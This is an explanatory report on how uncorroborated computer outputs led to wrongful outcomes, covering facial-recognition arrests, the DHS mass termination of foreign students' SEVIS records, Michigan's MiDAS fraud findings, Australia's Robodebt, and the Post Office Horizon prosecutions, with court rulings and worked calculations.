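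Osorio sued Kilmer, and on 6 November 2026 a federal judge, Chad Meredith, refused to end the case. He held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A valid-looking warrant normally defeats a claim of false arrest, unless the officer obtained it with statements that he knew were misleading or made with reckless disregard for the truth, and the remaining facts would not have justified the warrant. Meredith found that only the photo comparison in Kilmer's statement linked Osorio to the bank, while the rest described the crime.

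Kilmer had cited an earlier case in which an officer's failure to verify information did not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith answered that nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and that the information came from an FBI file. He thought failing to check the FBI's work was different from doing nothing to corroborate an answer from AI. That may be fair as law, but it puts a lot of trust in FBI files, many of which have not recorded how a case ended.

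Judge Meredith also denied Kilmer *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. Kilmer argued that no earlier decision had declared it unconstitutional to rely on facial recognition alone. Meredith replied that existing decisions already barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and from obtaining arrests with recklessly false statements, and that the violation would have been obvious even without those decisions. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by and then tells a judge that he used investigative tools. Meredith allowed that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but said that trusting it without question is not so different in principle.

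Meredith made this ruling at an early stage, when a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith noted that the evidence might reveal more about what happened, and that Kilmer could still win immunity later. Other federal courts do not have to follow a single trial judge's decision.

The ruling is also limited to uncorroborated matches. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after a false face match and a photo lineup. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail. The judge in her lawsuit called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) explains that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer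 did not immediately know of evidence that would have cleared her.

Kilmer allegedly had only the match. If an officer adds a lineup, a court may accept it as corroboration, even if it adds little to the match. In Dillon's case there was a lineup, but his lawyers allege that O'Connell already knew facts that pointed away from Dillon and kept them from the judge. Detroit has since changed its rules, and according to the ACLU, both Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a lineup.

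### How many wrongful arrests are there?

The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States as of July 2026, and in more than half of them a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. CBS News had reported "over a dozen" the month before. The ACLU's complaint names neither Osorio nor Killinger. If its count excludes them, the total is at least 17. No government body appears to publish a count.

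The real number is almost certainly higher, because cases can take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma arrested in June 2021, and her case did not become public until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St Louis did not become public for more than three years. Williams and Gatlin eventually found out that software had picked them. Osorio would not have learned this from Kilmer's sworn statement, and a defendant who takes a plea deal may never learn it.

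A useful error rate would need the number of people arrested after a match and the number of those who were innocent, and nobody seems to have published either figure. Dividing the 15 errors by the number of searches would be misleading. Police searches on Clearview alone had reached 2 million by June 2024, according to Biometric Update, but most searches presumably lead to no arrest, and many agencies use other systems. The 15 are also only the errors that somebody discovered and publicised.

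The New York Police Department reported that its facial recognition unit received 9,850 requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, some of them in murder and rape cases. A possible match only gives police a name to investigate, and the figure doesn't show how many of those people were guilty. The department also said it knew of no false arrest in the city caused by a match. That claim is now out of date, because New York police wrongly arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025.

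### The case for using it, and what accuracy tests measure

The argument for facial recognition is that many crimes leave only a picture of a stranger, and a search can give detectives somewhere to start. In a sample policy for local police, the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says that the technology improves investigations and public safety, but that a match alone is not probable cause. Some uses carry much less risk. In 2018, police in Maryland used a face search to identify the man they had already detained for the shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper, when fingerprint results were slow to arrive. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows searches to identify missing people, crime victims and the dead, where a mistake is unlikely to put anyone in jail.

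Without facial recognition, police often rely on a human witness, and mistaken witnesses have helped convict many people whom DNA tests later cleared. The software may well be more reliable than a stranger's memory. But a search of tens of millions of photographs is much more likely than a book of local mugshots to turn up an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect. If police then show that person's photograph to a witness, they add the risk of a mistaken witness to the risk of a false match.

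Facial recognition algorithms have become very accurate under good conditions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tests them continuously. In 2018 it reported that the best ones failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% four years earlier, and the leading algorithms have improved since. NIST also found in 2019 that many algorithms produced more false positives for some groups than for others. In one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person, false positive rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In database searches, some of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference in false positives between groups.

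These results do not carry over directly to police work. The 2019 tests used official photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures, not surveillance footage. The 0.2% figure also describes searches for people who are in the database. It does not cover searches where the culprit is missing from it and the closest face belongs to someone else. Better cameras would help with blurred images, but not with this problem. The bank's camera in Florence recorded the suspect's face unobstructed, and the software still led the detective to Osorio.

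## What happens when a whole population is checked against a database?

In a mass check, an agency searches a database for anything held against the people on a list, whether or not they have attracted suspicion, whereas a facial recognition search starts with a crime and is used to find a person. Software can compare a million names almost as easily as a hundred, so an agency can check everyone. In a group of a million, an error rate of 1 in 200 affects 5,000 people.

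In early 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the names of just under 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI database that police search for warrants. Officials called the operation the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative". By early May, the government had terminated about 5,500 students' immigration records. The office responsible had initiated about six such terminations in all of 2024.

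A foreign student's visa, status and database record are separate things. An F-1 *visa* lets a student travel to the United States and ask to enter. *Status* is the permission to stay and study, and it can outlast the visa. The Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (*SEVIS*) is the database in which universities and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of DHS, record whether students are keeping to the conditions of their status.

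### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

Much of what the public knows about the operation comes from Andre Watson, a senior DHS official whose staff supported it. He answered a judge's questions on 29 April 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran the names in batches over two to three weeks and got more than 16,000 hits.

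Staff then checked whether each hit belonged to the student. The list fell to 13,900 and then to just over 6,400. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics, attributes the reduction to removing false matches. If so, about 60% of the original hits were for somebody else.

Officials did not act on the first list, which would have been disastrous. A later quality check found only 23 more false matches, about 1 in 280 if the check covered all 6,400 names. The matching of people to records was fairly careful, but the students' lawsuits were about what the records meant.

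### An entry marked "DISMISSED"

Mansi Reddy Bushireddy came from India in 2022 to study for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Texas at Arlington. Police arrested her for shoplifting in April 2023, and she was charged with a misdemeanour. The charge was dismissed that August after she took an awareness course and did community service. ICE still terminated her SEVIS record on 4 April 2025. According to *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the spreadsheet entry on which ICE apparently acted listed the outcome as "DISMISSED".

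Under the regulations, a student can lose status for a crime if a court convicts them, the crime is one of violence, and the possible sentence is more than a year. Bushireddy's case met none of these conditions. The entry was accurate and about her, but it was a mistake to read it as a breach of the rule.

Akshar Patel, whose lawsuit led to the April hearing, was in much the same position. His entry read "case dismissed". The judge and press reports called his offence a speeding ticket, but her restraining order in *Patel v. Lyons* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) describes an arrest for reckless driving in November 2018 and the dismissal of the charge three months later. He had told government agencies about the matter at least twice when applying to stay in the country, and they had let him stay, but the mass check treated it as new.

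For another student, Manoj Mashatti, the outcome was missing. He had been arrested for drunk driving in 2022, and the charge was dismissed under a plea agreement. *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that ICE told the court the disposition was "unknown" when it matched his record. Criminal records often lack an outcome, so staff running a search this large should have expected many such gaps. An unknown outcome is a reason to call the courthouse, but ICE treated it the same way as a dismissal, and apparently the same way as a conviction.

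These cases come from people who sued, and a student with a serious conviction would have had less reason to sue. There seems to be no public breakdown of how many of the 5,500 had been convicted of anything. But the trigger was broad. Watson agreed in court that NCIC includes people who were arrested but not convicted, people who were never charged, and missing persons.

### Fifteen minutes for 735 people

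Watson's division sent its results to the State Department, which issues and revokes visas. One batch, which included Patel, can be followed by email:

- On 1 April 2025 at 4:58 pm, Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students for review and "any action deemed appropriate".
- On 2 April at 3:35 pm, the State Department replied with the names in two groups. For students with valid visas, it asked how DHS wanted it to prioritise revoking them. For those without, it asked DHS to terminate their SEVIS status, since there was no visa to revoke.
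- At 3:50 pm, a division chief at DHS gave the instruction to terminate everyone on the list in SEVIS.

The last step took 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. Divided among 735 people, that is

900 ÷ 735 ≈ 1.2 seconds per name.

It also went further than the email it answered, which had not asked for students with valid visas to lose their SEVIS records.

Watson maintained that there had been a "case-by-case review" before the list went out. He said his staff had sorted the hits by charge and any disposition. The judge, Ana Reyes, had already described the process as two emails, one reading "here are the people" and the other "get rid of them all". When she asked whether anyone had assessed Patel individually, Watson answered that "each record was scrutinized based on the criminal history". Reyes replied that Patel's record clearly showed a dismissed case, and that anyone looking at it would know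 he was not a criminal.

The 1.2-second figure is a little unfair to Watson because it covers only the final instruction. Twenty people working eight hours a day for 15 days would have had nine minutes for each of the 16,000 hits, and ten people working the same hours for ten days would have had three. Either is enough time to read the word "dismissed", and staff may well have read it and typed it into a spreadsheet.

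The review made no visible difference to what happened next. Watson testified that all of the names came back from the State Department, which had revoked more than 3,000 visas and identified the rest as already expired. The replies separated students by whether they still had a visa, not by what they had done. AIP concluded that it remains unclear whether the review at either department spared anyone. This is hard to call human review by the definition used here, because although people could see the evidence, there is no sign that what they saw could change the outcome.

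### The wrong item on a menu

Ending a record in SEVIS requires choosing a reason from a drop-down list. The reason chosen for these students was "otherwise failing to maintain status", followed by a note that a criminal records check had identified the student "and/or" that the student's visa had been revoked. A student could not tell from the note which of the two had happened, or which crime it referred to.

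The choice of reason mattered because, according to the government's website, students with this code had no grace period and had to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. They could also lose permission to work. Yet the government's lawyer, Johnny Walker, told Reyes that Patel had been lawfully present the whole time, and that the code was "not necessarily the right one". He guessed that someone had picked it because it was a sort of catch-all, and perhaps the only option with a box where ICE could type a note about the NCIC hit.

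If Walker was right, thousands of people were told to leave the United States because a form had a text box in one place and not in others, though he stressed that he had no first-hand information. Whatever the reason, recording a database hit under that heading turned it into an accusation of breaking immigration rules, and universities acted on the heading. Some students had to stop attending classes.

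Watson called the terminations a "red flag", meant to prompt a check on whether the student was still complying. That is a reasonable use for a hit, and close to treating it as an investigative lead. Reyes pointed out that DHS could have written to the universities to ask them to check. She said that if anyone had written to Patel first, he or his lawyers would have explained that he was in status, and the termination would not have happened. His lawyer represented about 125 students and knew of none who had received notice beforehand.

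### What the courts decided

By the end of April 2025 there were about 60 lawsuits across the country, some with many plaintiffs. Judges issued a series of emergency orders, and ICE reactivated the records on 25 April. It then argued that the remaining cases were *moot*, meaning there was nothing left for a court to decide.

This worked for a while. In May 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused Bushireddy's request for an order protecting her record for the rest of the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bushireddy v. Lyons* explains that Sooknanan thought the termination was probably unlawful, but found no irreparable harm after the government swore that it had restored the record.

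The final rulings went against ICE. Reyes ruled for Patel on 27 February 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Patel v. Lyons*. Business Standard's *ICE unlawfully cancelled Indian student's F-1 visa* reports that the judge held the termination arbitrary and unlawful. Sooknanan ruled for Bushireddy on 18 March and barred the government from terminating her record for any reason not found in a statute or regulation. Mashatti won in July.

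Apart from mootness, the government had two main defences. First, it argued that ending a SEVIS record does not end a student's status, so there was no final decision for a court to review. Sooknanan asked why, in that case, ICE had terminated the records, and the judge in Mashatti's case also rejected the argument. Second, the government argued that complaints about wrong government records belong under the Privacy Act, which lets people ask an agency to correct them. But it acknowledged that only citizens and permanent residents can sue under that act, so its argument would have sent the students to a law they could not sue under.

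Sooknanan found ICE's decision *arbitrary and capricious*, the legal term for agency action without a reasoned connection between the facts and the result. The government's whole file on the termination was a handful of emails and several spreadsheet pages, with other people's names blacked out. It contained no explanation of how a dismissed shoplifting charge amounted to a failure to maintain status.

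### What reinstatement did not undo

SEVIS keeps every change to a student's record, and ICE says it cannot delete the entries showing that it terminated a record and then restored it. An official who looks up Bushireddy in five years will find a termination for failing to maintain status, an accurate entry that someone could misread.

The revoked visas are a bigger problem, because the State Department did not restore them after ICE reversed its terminations. The students can stay and study, but if they visit home they need a new visa to return. They must then explain the old revocation to a consular officer, and courts generally will not review a refusal. When Sooknanan raised this at a hearing, the government's lawyer answered that nobody was preventing Bushireddy from going home.

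An ICE policy of 26 April 2025 may make a repeat easier to defend. The policy, as described in AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, lets ICE end a student's SEVIS record once the State Department has revoked the student's visa with immediate effect. The State Department may consider unfavourable information from ICE when deciding whether to revoke a visa. ICE could therefore send the department a database match and, if the department revoked the visa, use the revocation as a ground for ending the record. The revocation would look like an independent decision by another department, although it might rest on the same dismissed charge.

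Nobody outside the government can say how often this happens. In May 2025 a judge in California issued a nationwide order that stopped DHS from reversing the reinstatements, and as of March 2026 AIP had found no sign that mass terminations had resumed. But the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, most of them after what it called encounters with law enforcement, and it has not said whether a database match alone was enough to revoke a visa.

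Sooknanan wrote that no court could review the visa revocations, but two days after her ruling Judge Patti Saris in Boston disagreed and let a higher-education group's challenge to them go ahead, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026) reports. A federal court in California has also declined to dismiss a students' suit against the initiative, according to Courthouse News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026).

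### Michigan: a discrepancy becomes fraud

The student initiative had people at every stage, though they changed little. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had earlier let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide on its own that people had committed fraud. It did so for almost two years after introducing the system in October 2013.

MiDAS and Robodebt, the Australian scheme described below, were benefit systems, not part of criminal justice. This report includes them because their findings carried penalties or accusations of dishonesty, and because they show the same kind of misreading on a larger scale.

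MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with information from employers and other sources. A mismatch has many innocent explanations, such as a typing error, a late pay cheque or an employer's mistake. Fraud requires a deliberate lie, which comparing two numbers cannot establish. MiDAS used a questionnaire to address intent.

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeals court ruling, describes the process as alleged by the people who sued. The multiple-choice questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. The agency often sent it to an online account that the person had stopped using when their benefits ended. If no answer came within ten days, or if the answer fitted the program's criteria, MiDAS recorded fraud without an employee having to look at the case.

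MiDAS also misread pay. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported them by week. The program spread the quarterly total across the weeks, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings in March.

The penalty could reach four times the overpayment, plus 12% interest. A person accused of wrongly taking $5,000 could owe

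$5,000 + (4 × $5,000) = $25,000

before interest. The agency could take this from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when the money disappeared.

The agency later re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and reversed 93% of them. In a wider review in 2017, it found that 85% of 40,195 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap between the error rates is only a rough guide to how much the staff helped.

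Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages for violations of their right to due process. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, about seven years after the automatic findings ended, and the payments came later still. By then, people had lost homes or gone bankrupt, according to their lawyers and press accounts, which refunding a penalty does not reverse.

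### Australia: the average that nobody earned

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. It repeated MiDAS's mistake about pay, but over a whole year. Centrelink pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The scheme took the person's annual earnings from tax office records, divided them by the number of fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

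Suppose that a woman works from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year. She has no earnings in that time and correctly declares none. The scheme calculates

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

She now appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and declared none of it. Over 13 fortnights, that makes A$13,000 of undeclared income that never existed. The tax office's total and Centrelink's fortnightly figures are both correct, and the error comes entirely from dividing the total evenly across fortnights.

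It is possible to estimate the debt as well. In 2016–17 a jobseeker on the main unemployment benefit could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing anything. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar up to A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore reduce it by

(150 × 0.50) + (746 × 0.60) = A$522.60,

which was nearly the whole payment for a single person. Over 13 fortnights, the woman would owe about A$6,800 for having told the truth. (Averaging also makes her look poorer in the months when she worked, but she wasn't claiming then, so nothing cancels the error out.)

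Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and people who claim unemployment benefits are the least likely to. Centrelink had used averages before, but staff had usually investigated a mismatch, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. Under the new scheme, the person had to find the payslips, sometimes for work done years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't find them, Centrelink used the average. It often added a 10% recovery fee and passed debts to private collectors. The number of these interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

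In November 2019 the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that her averaged debt had no lawful basis. The law required evidence of what a person had earned in each fortnight, which an average does not provide. In a later class action, a judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and said it had made many people feel like criminals. She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. Ministers and senior officials went ahead, and some of them later misled others about the scheme's legality or failed to act on what they knew. The commission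 also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

The government has repaid or cancelled the debts, including more than A$700 million it had already collected. Separately, a 2021 settlement provided A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to add A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring the total to A$587 million.

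### Who has to prove what

In all three programmes, the check was cheap, the trigger was unusually broad, and the person flagged had to disprove the result. These features reinforce each other. A cheap check makes it easy to include everyone. A broad trigger then produces more hits than staff can investigate, and the obvious way to clear them is to make each person explain their own hit.

Normally, whoever makes an accusation has to prove it. Shifting that burden can produce a high error rate even when every reply gets a perfect decision. Imagine that an agency sends 10,000 people a letter about a mismatch, that 1,000 of them really did cheat, and that three in ten of the letters go unanswered. Everyone who replies gets the correct result, and silence counts as guilt. The agency finds all 1,000 cheats, but it also finds

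9,000 × 0.3 = 2,700

honest people guilty. Of its 3,700 findings, 73% are wrong. These figures are invented, but they show that Michigan's 85% does not require an especially bad calculation. Unanswered letters and a rule about silence could account for much of it. (Why so few people challenge such decisions is a subject of its own.)

The burden also fell on the people less able to meet it. Centrelink could get payroll records from an employer more easily than a former casual worker could. Claimants in Michigan had to prove that they had not meant to deceive anyone, often on forms they had filled in years before. The government's own spreadsheet already contained Bushireddy's defence, but she had to hire lawyers to get someone to act on it.

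Comparing databases can still be useful. Some people do claim benefits while working, and a government has good reason to want to know if a visa holder has committed a violent crime. By the agency's own figures, MiDAS was right about several thousand people. A mismatch is a sensible reason to ask a question, and asking takes less work than the people running these programmes assumed. Half an hour for each of the 6,400 students on the final list comes to 3,200 hours, or four weeks' work for 20 people, only a little longer than the matching took.

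## Why have courts convicted people on faulty computer records?

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. This happened even though a criminal trial should put the burden of proof back on the prosecution, which has to make the jury sure of guilt. The defendant also has a lawyer, and a judge can stop a weak case.

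Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, gives more than 700 Horizon convictions, while the Law Gazette gives more than 900. The lower figure seems to cover only cases the Post Office prosecuted itself, and the higher one adds those of other public prosecutors.

### A shortfall that exists only in the accounts

A *sub-postmaster* runs a branch under contract to the state-owned Post Office, usually inside a shop. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, a computer accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each stamp sale, pension payment, cash delivery and other transaction, and used these records to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the total. If the total was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch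 had a *shortfall*.

A shortfall is therefore the result of a subtraction, and an error in either number can produce one. Theft makes the cash too low. A software fault can make the expected figure too high. In 2015, for example, a clerk at a small branch run from Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000, but the screen did not close, so the clerk kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be missing

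(4 × £8,000) − £8,000 = £24,000.

Fujitsu looked back over five years and found 112 duplicated deliveries, most of which somebody had corrected at the time.

Faults like this affected a tiny share of transactions, and prosecutors relied on that when they called Horizon robust. But if 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a serious false shortfall once in 10,000 balances, there will be about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 in 15 years. (The error rate is invented. The number of branches is about right for 2010.) Horizon's good record in thousands of other branches was weak evidence about a branch that came to the Post Office's attention because its figures didn't add up. A jury needed to know whether software faults were rarer than theft by sub-postmasters, which is presumably rare too.

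### From shortfall to charge

The contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall they could not explain. They could not start the next accounting period without accepting Horizon's figure, and anyone who couldn't pay risked losing their branch. Some reported cash they did not have so that the accounts would balance and the branch could open in the morning.

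Doing that is *false accounting*, a crime under the Theft Act 1968. Horizon's false record had led a sub-postmaster to knowingly create another. Investigators could now point to a real lie, and a sub-postmaster who had admitted inventing a figure would find it hard to convince anyone that Horizon's figure was wrong.

The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions. English law lets private bodies prosecute, and the Post Office had its own investigators and lawyers, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also decided whether to charge someone with taking it. It often charged people with theft and then accepted a guilty plea to false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran the post office in the Hampshire village of South Warnborough, was charged with theft over a shortfall of about £36,000 and pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Post Office's investigator had reported that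 he could find no evidence of theft.

### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in June 2005. By her account, the branch's accounts showed a shortfall on the first day, while a Post Office trainer was beside her. She covered the losses from the shop's takings and borrowed from relatives. She also caught employees stealing, which seemed to explain the shortfalls, but they continued after she dismissed those employees. To keep the branch open, she declared cash that was not there.

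In January 2008, auditors found more than £70,000 missing. The Post Office charged Misra with false accounting, which she admitted, and with stealing £74,609.84, which she denied.

Her defence depended on Horizon's figure being wrong. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways the software might have failed, but he needed Fujitsu's transaction data and fault records to find out whether it had. He received only part of what he asked for. Her lawyers applied more than once to stop the case because of the missing material, but judges refused.

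The trial took place at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew Horizon well, testified for the Post Office. The jury heard about one earlier fault, at a branch in Falkirk, but Jenkins said it had not affected West Byfleet. The judge reminded the jurors that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money, and no sign of her spending large sums. He also asked whether they accepted the prosecution's argument that Horizon was a tried and tested system in use at thousands of post offices. The jury convicted her, and in November, when she was eight weeks pregnant, the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

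The jury never heard about another bug, which affected about 60 branches. Under certain conditions, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the Post Office's central accounts, so the Post Office saw a loss that the sub-postmaster could not see. Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss the bug shortly before the trial, and the notes of the meeting mention the possible effect on court cases as one reason to worry about it becoming known. According to evidence at the later public inquiry, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a note about the bug on 8 October, three days before the trial began, but Misra's lawyers did not.

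That bug was in a newer version of Horizon, so it can't have caused Misra's losses, but knowing about it would still have helped her defence. It contradicted the claim that Horizon was robust, and it would have given McLachlan a good reason to ask what else Fujitsu knew. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

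### What a defendant had to show

English law once required proof that a computer worked. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could not use a statement in a computer-produced document without first showing two things. There had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use had made the statement inaccurate, and the computer had to have been operating properly at the time, or else any fault must not have affected the output. (Unlike the American exclusionary rule, section 69 was about whether the evidence was any good.)

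In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69, saying it served no useful purpose. The Post Office had argued for repeal. According to the Law Gazette, it complained that prosecutions might fail simply because the evidence did not meet the "technical requirements". Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year the first Horizon prosecutions began.

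Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The barrister Paul Marshall, whose criticism appears in Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or the operator's own fault. The bug that staff discussed before Misra's trial was not obvious to the operator, nor was it the operator's fault.

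In principle, a defendant can defeat the presumption fairly easily. The Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if the defence shows that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster could usually show only that there was a shortfall and swear that she had not taken the money, and a guilty person would say the same. Evidence of an actual malfunction was in Fujitsu's error logs. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* also objects that the burden falls on the people least able to meet it.

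Defendants should have been helped by a separate rule, set out in Stone King's *Modernising disclosure in criminal cases*, that prosecutors must give the defence any material they have gathered that could support its case or undermine their own. But the defence rarely knows what material exists, so it cannot easily tell when prosecutors have held something back.

### How the convictions fell

The first full examination of Horizon came in a civil case that Alan Bates and 554 other claimants, most of them former sub-postmasters, brought against the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that the original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts from a distance without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

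In April 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions and quashed 39, including Misra's and Hamilton's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose serious problems with Horizon, so defendants whose cases depended on Horizon's figures could not have had a fair trial. It also called those prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. In the three appeals that failed, the judges decided Horizon's figures had not been essential to the case.

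Appeals dealt with a few people at a time, and by early 2024 only about 100 had succeeded. After a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024, which quashed all the remaining convictions that met its conditions on a single day. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the government set out to overturn around 900 convictions. The conditions were based on the date, the type of offence and whether the branch used Horizon, and nobody had to re-examine the evidence. The Act has therefore probably cleared some people who did steal, a risk that ministers accepted.

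The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses. It published its first volume, covering compensation and the effect on victims, on 8 July 2025. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and that at least 59 had considered suicide. The final report, which should deal with who knew what, had not been published by late November 2026. Rowe reports that police were then focusing on 15 suspects and still preparing files for prosecutors to decide on charges.

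By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion in redress to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most had not been convicted but had lost money or their branch over shortfalls that never reached a criminal court.

### A courtroom full of people

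Michigan's MiDAS recorded fraud without an employee looking at the case, whereas Horizon only kept accounts. Auditors, investigators, lawyers, two experts, several judges and 12 jurors all looked at Misra's case before she went to prison.

Few of the people involved in Misra's case could check Horizon's balance. The auditors could recount the cash, but they compared it with that same balance. The judge and jury had to weigh Misra's honesty without being able to examine the software. None of them could carry out a full human review, because none could see the evidence that Horizon's figure might be wrong. Automation bias may also help explain the verdict.

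It explains much less about the Post Office, which had information that the jury lacked. Each sub-postmaster knew about one branch, while the Post Office and Fujitsu received complaints from all over the country. Many of the victims say the Post Office told them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had known of bugs and left them out of his evidence, and that prosecutors should not use him as an expert again. Misra had finished her sentence by then, but the Post Office did not tell her, and the advice emerged only during the appeals, more than seven years later. (Jenkins told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him.)

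### Would a different rule have saved them?

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, tried to bring section 69 back in February 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), her amendment would have made prosecutors offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the relevant hardware and software were reliable, which would also have given the defence something to challenge. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the proposal in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). University researchers from Probable Futures would put the burden on software developers as well as prosecutors, and have prosecutors treat a system's known errors as evidence that may help clear the defendant.

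The case for some such rule is strong, but the history does not prove that section 69 would have protected sub-postmasters. In Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the journalist Nick Wallis says he knows of no case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone cited the presumption. The old test was also easier to pass than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective satisfy it by testifying that the shop's tills had been working. Jenkins could presumably have satisfied it for Horizon in the same way.

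An older Post Office program, Capture, gives further reason for doubt. Some branches used it between 1992 and 2000, when section 69 was still in force, and a 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that it was probably faulty too, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. The Post Office prosecuted Capture users anyway. By May 2026, two of their convictions had reached the Court of Appeal, along with one based on another early system. The Post Office was opposing all three appeals, although its chairman, Nigel Railton, had told MPs in January that Parliament should overturn such convictions together, as it did with Horizon.

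The Ministry of Justice blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It points out in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but a duty to prove reliability would make concealment harder, because a prosecutor could no longer stay silent about error logs and would need a witness to swear that he had checked them. Automatic disclosure of known faults would probably have helped Misra more than a general certificate that Horizon worked.

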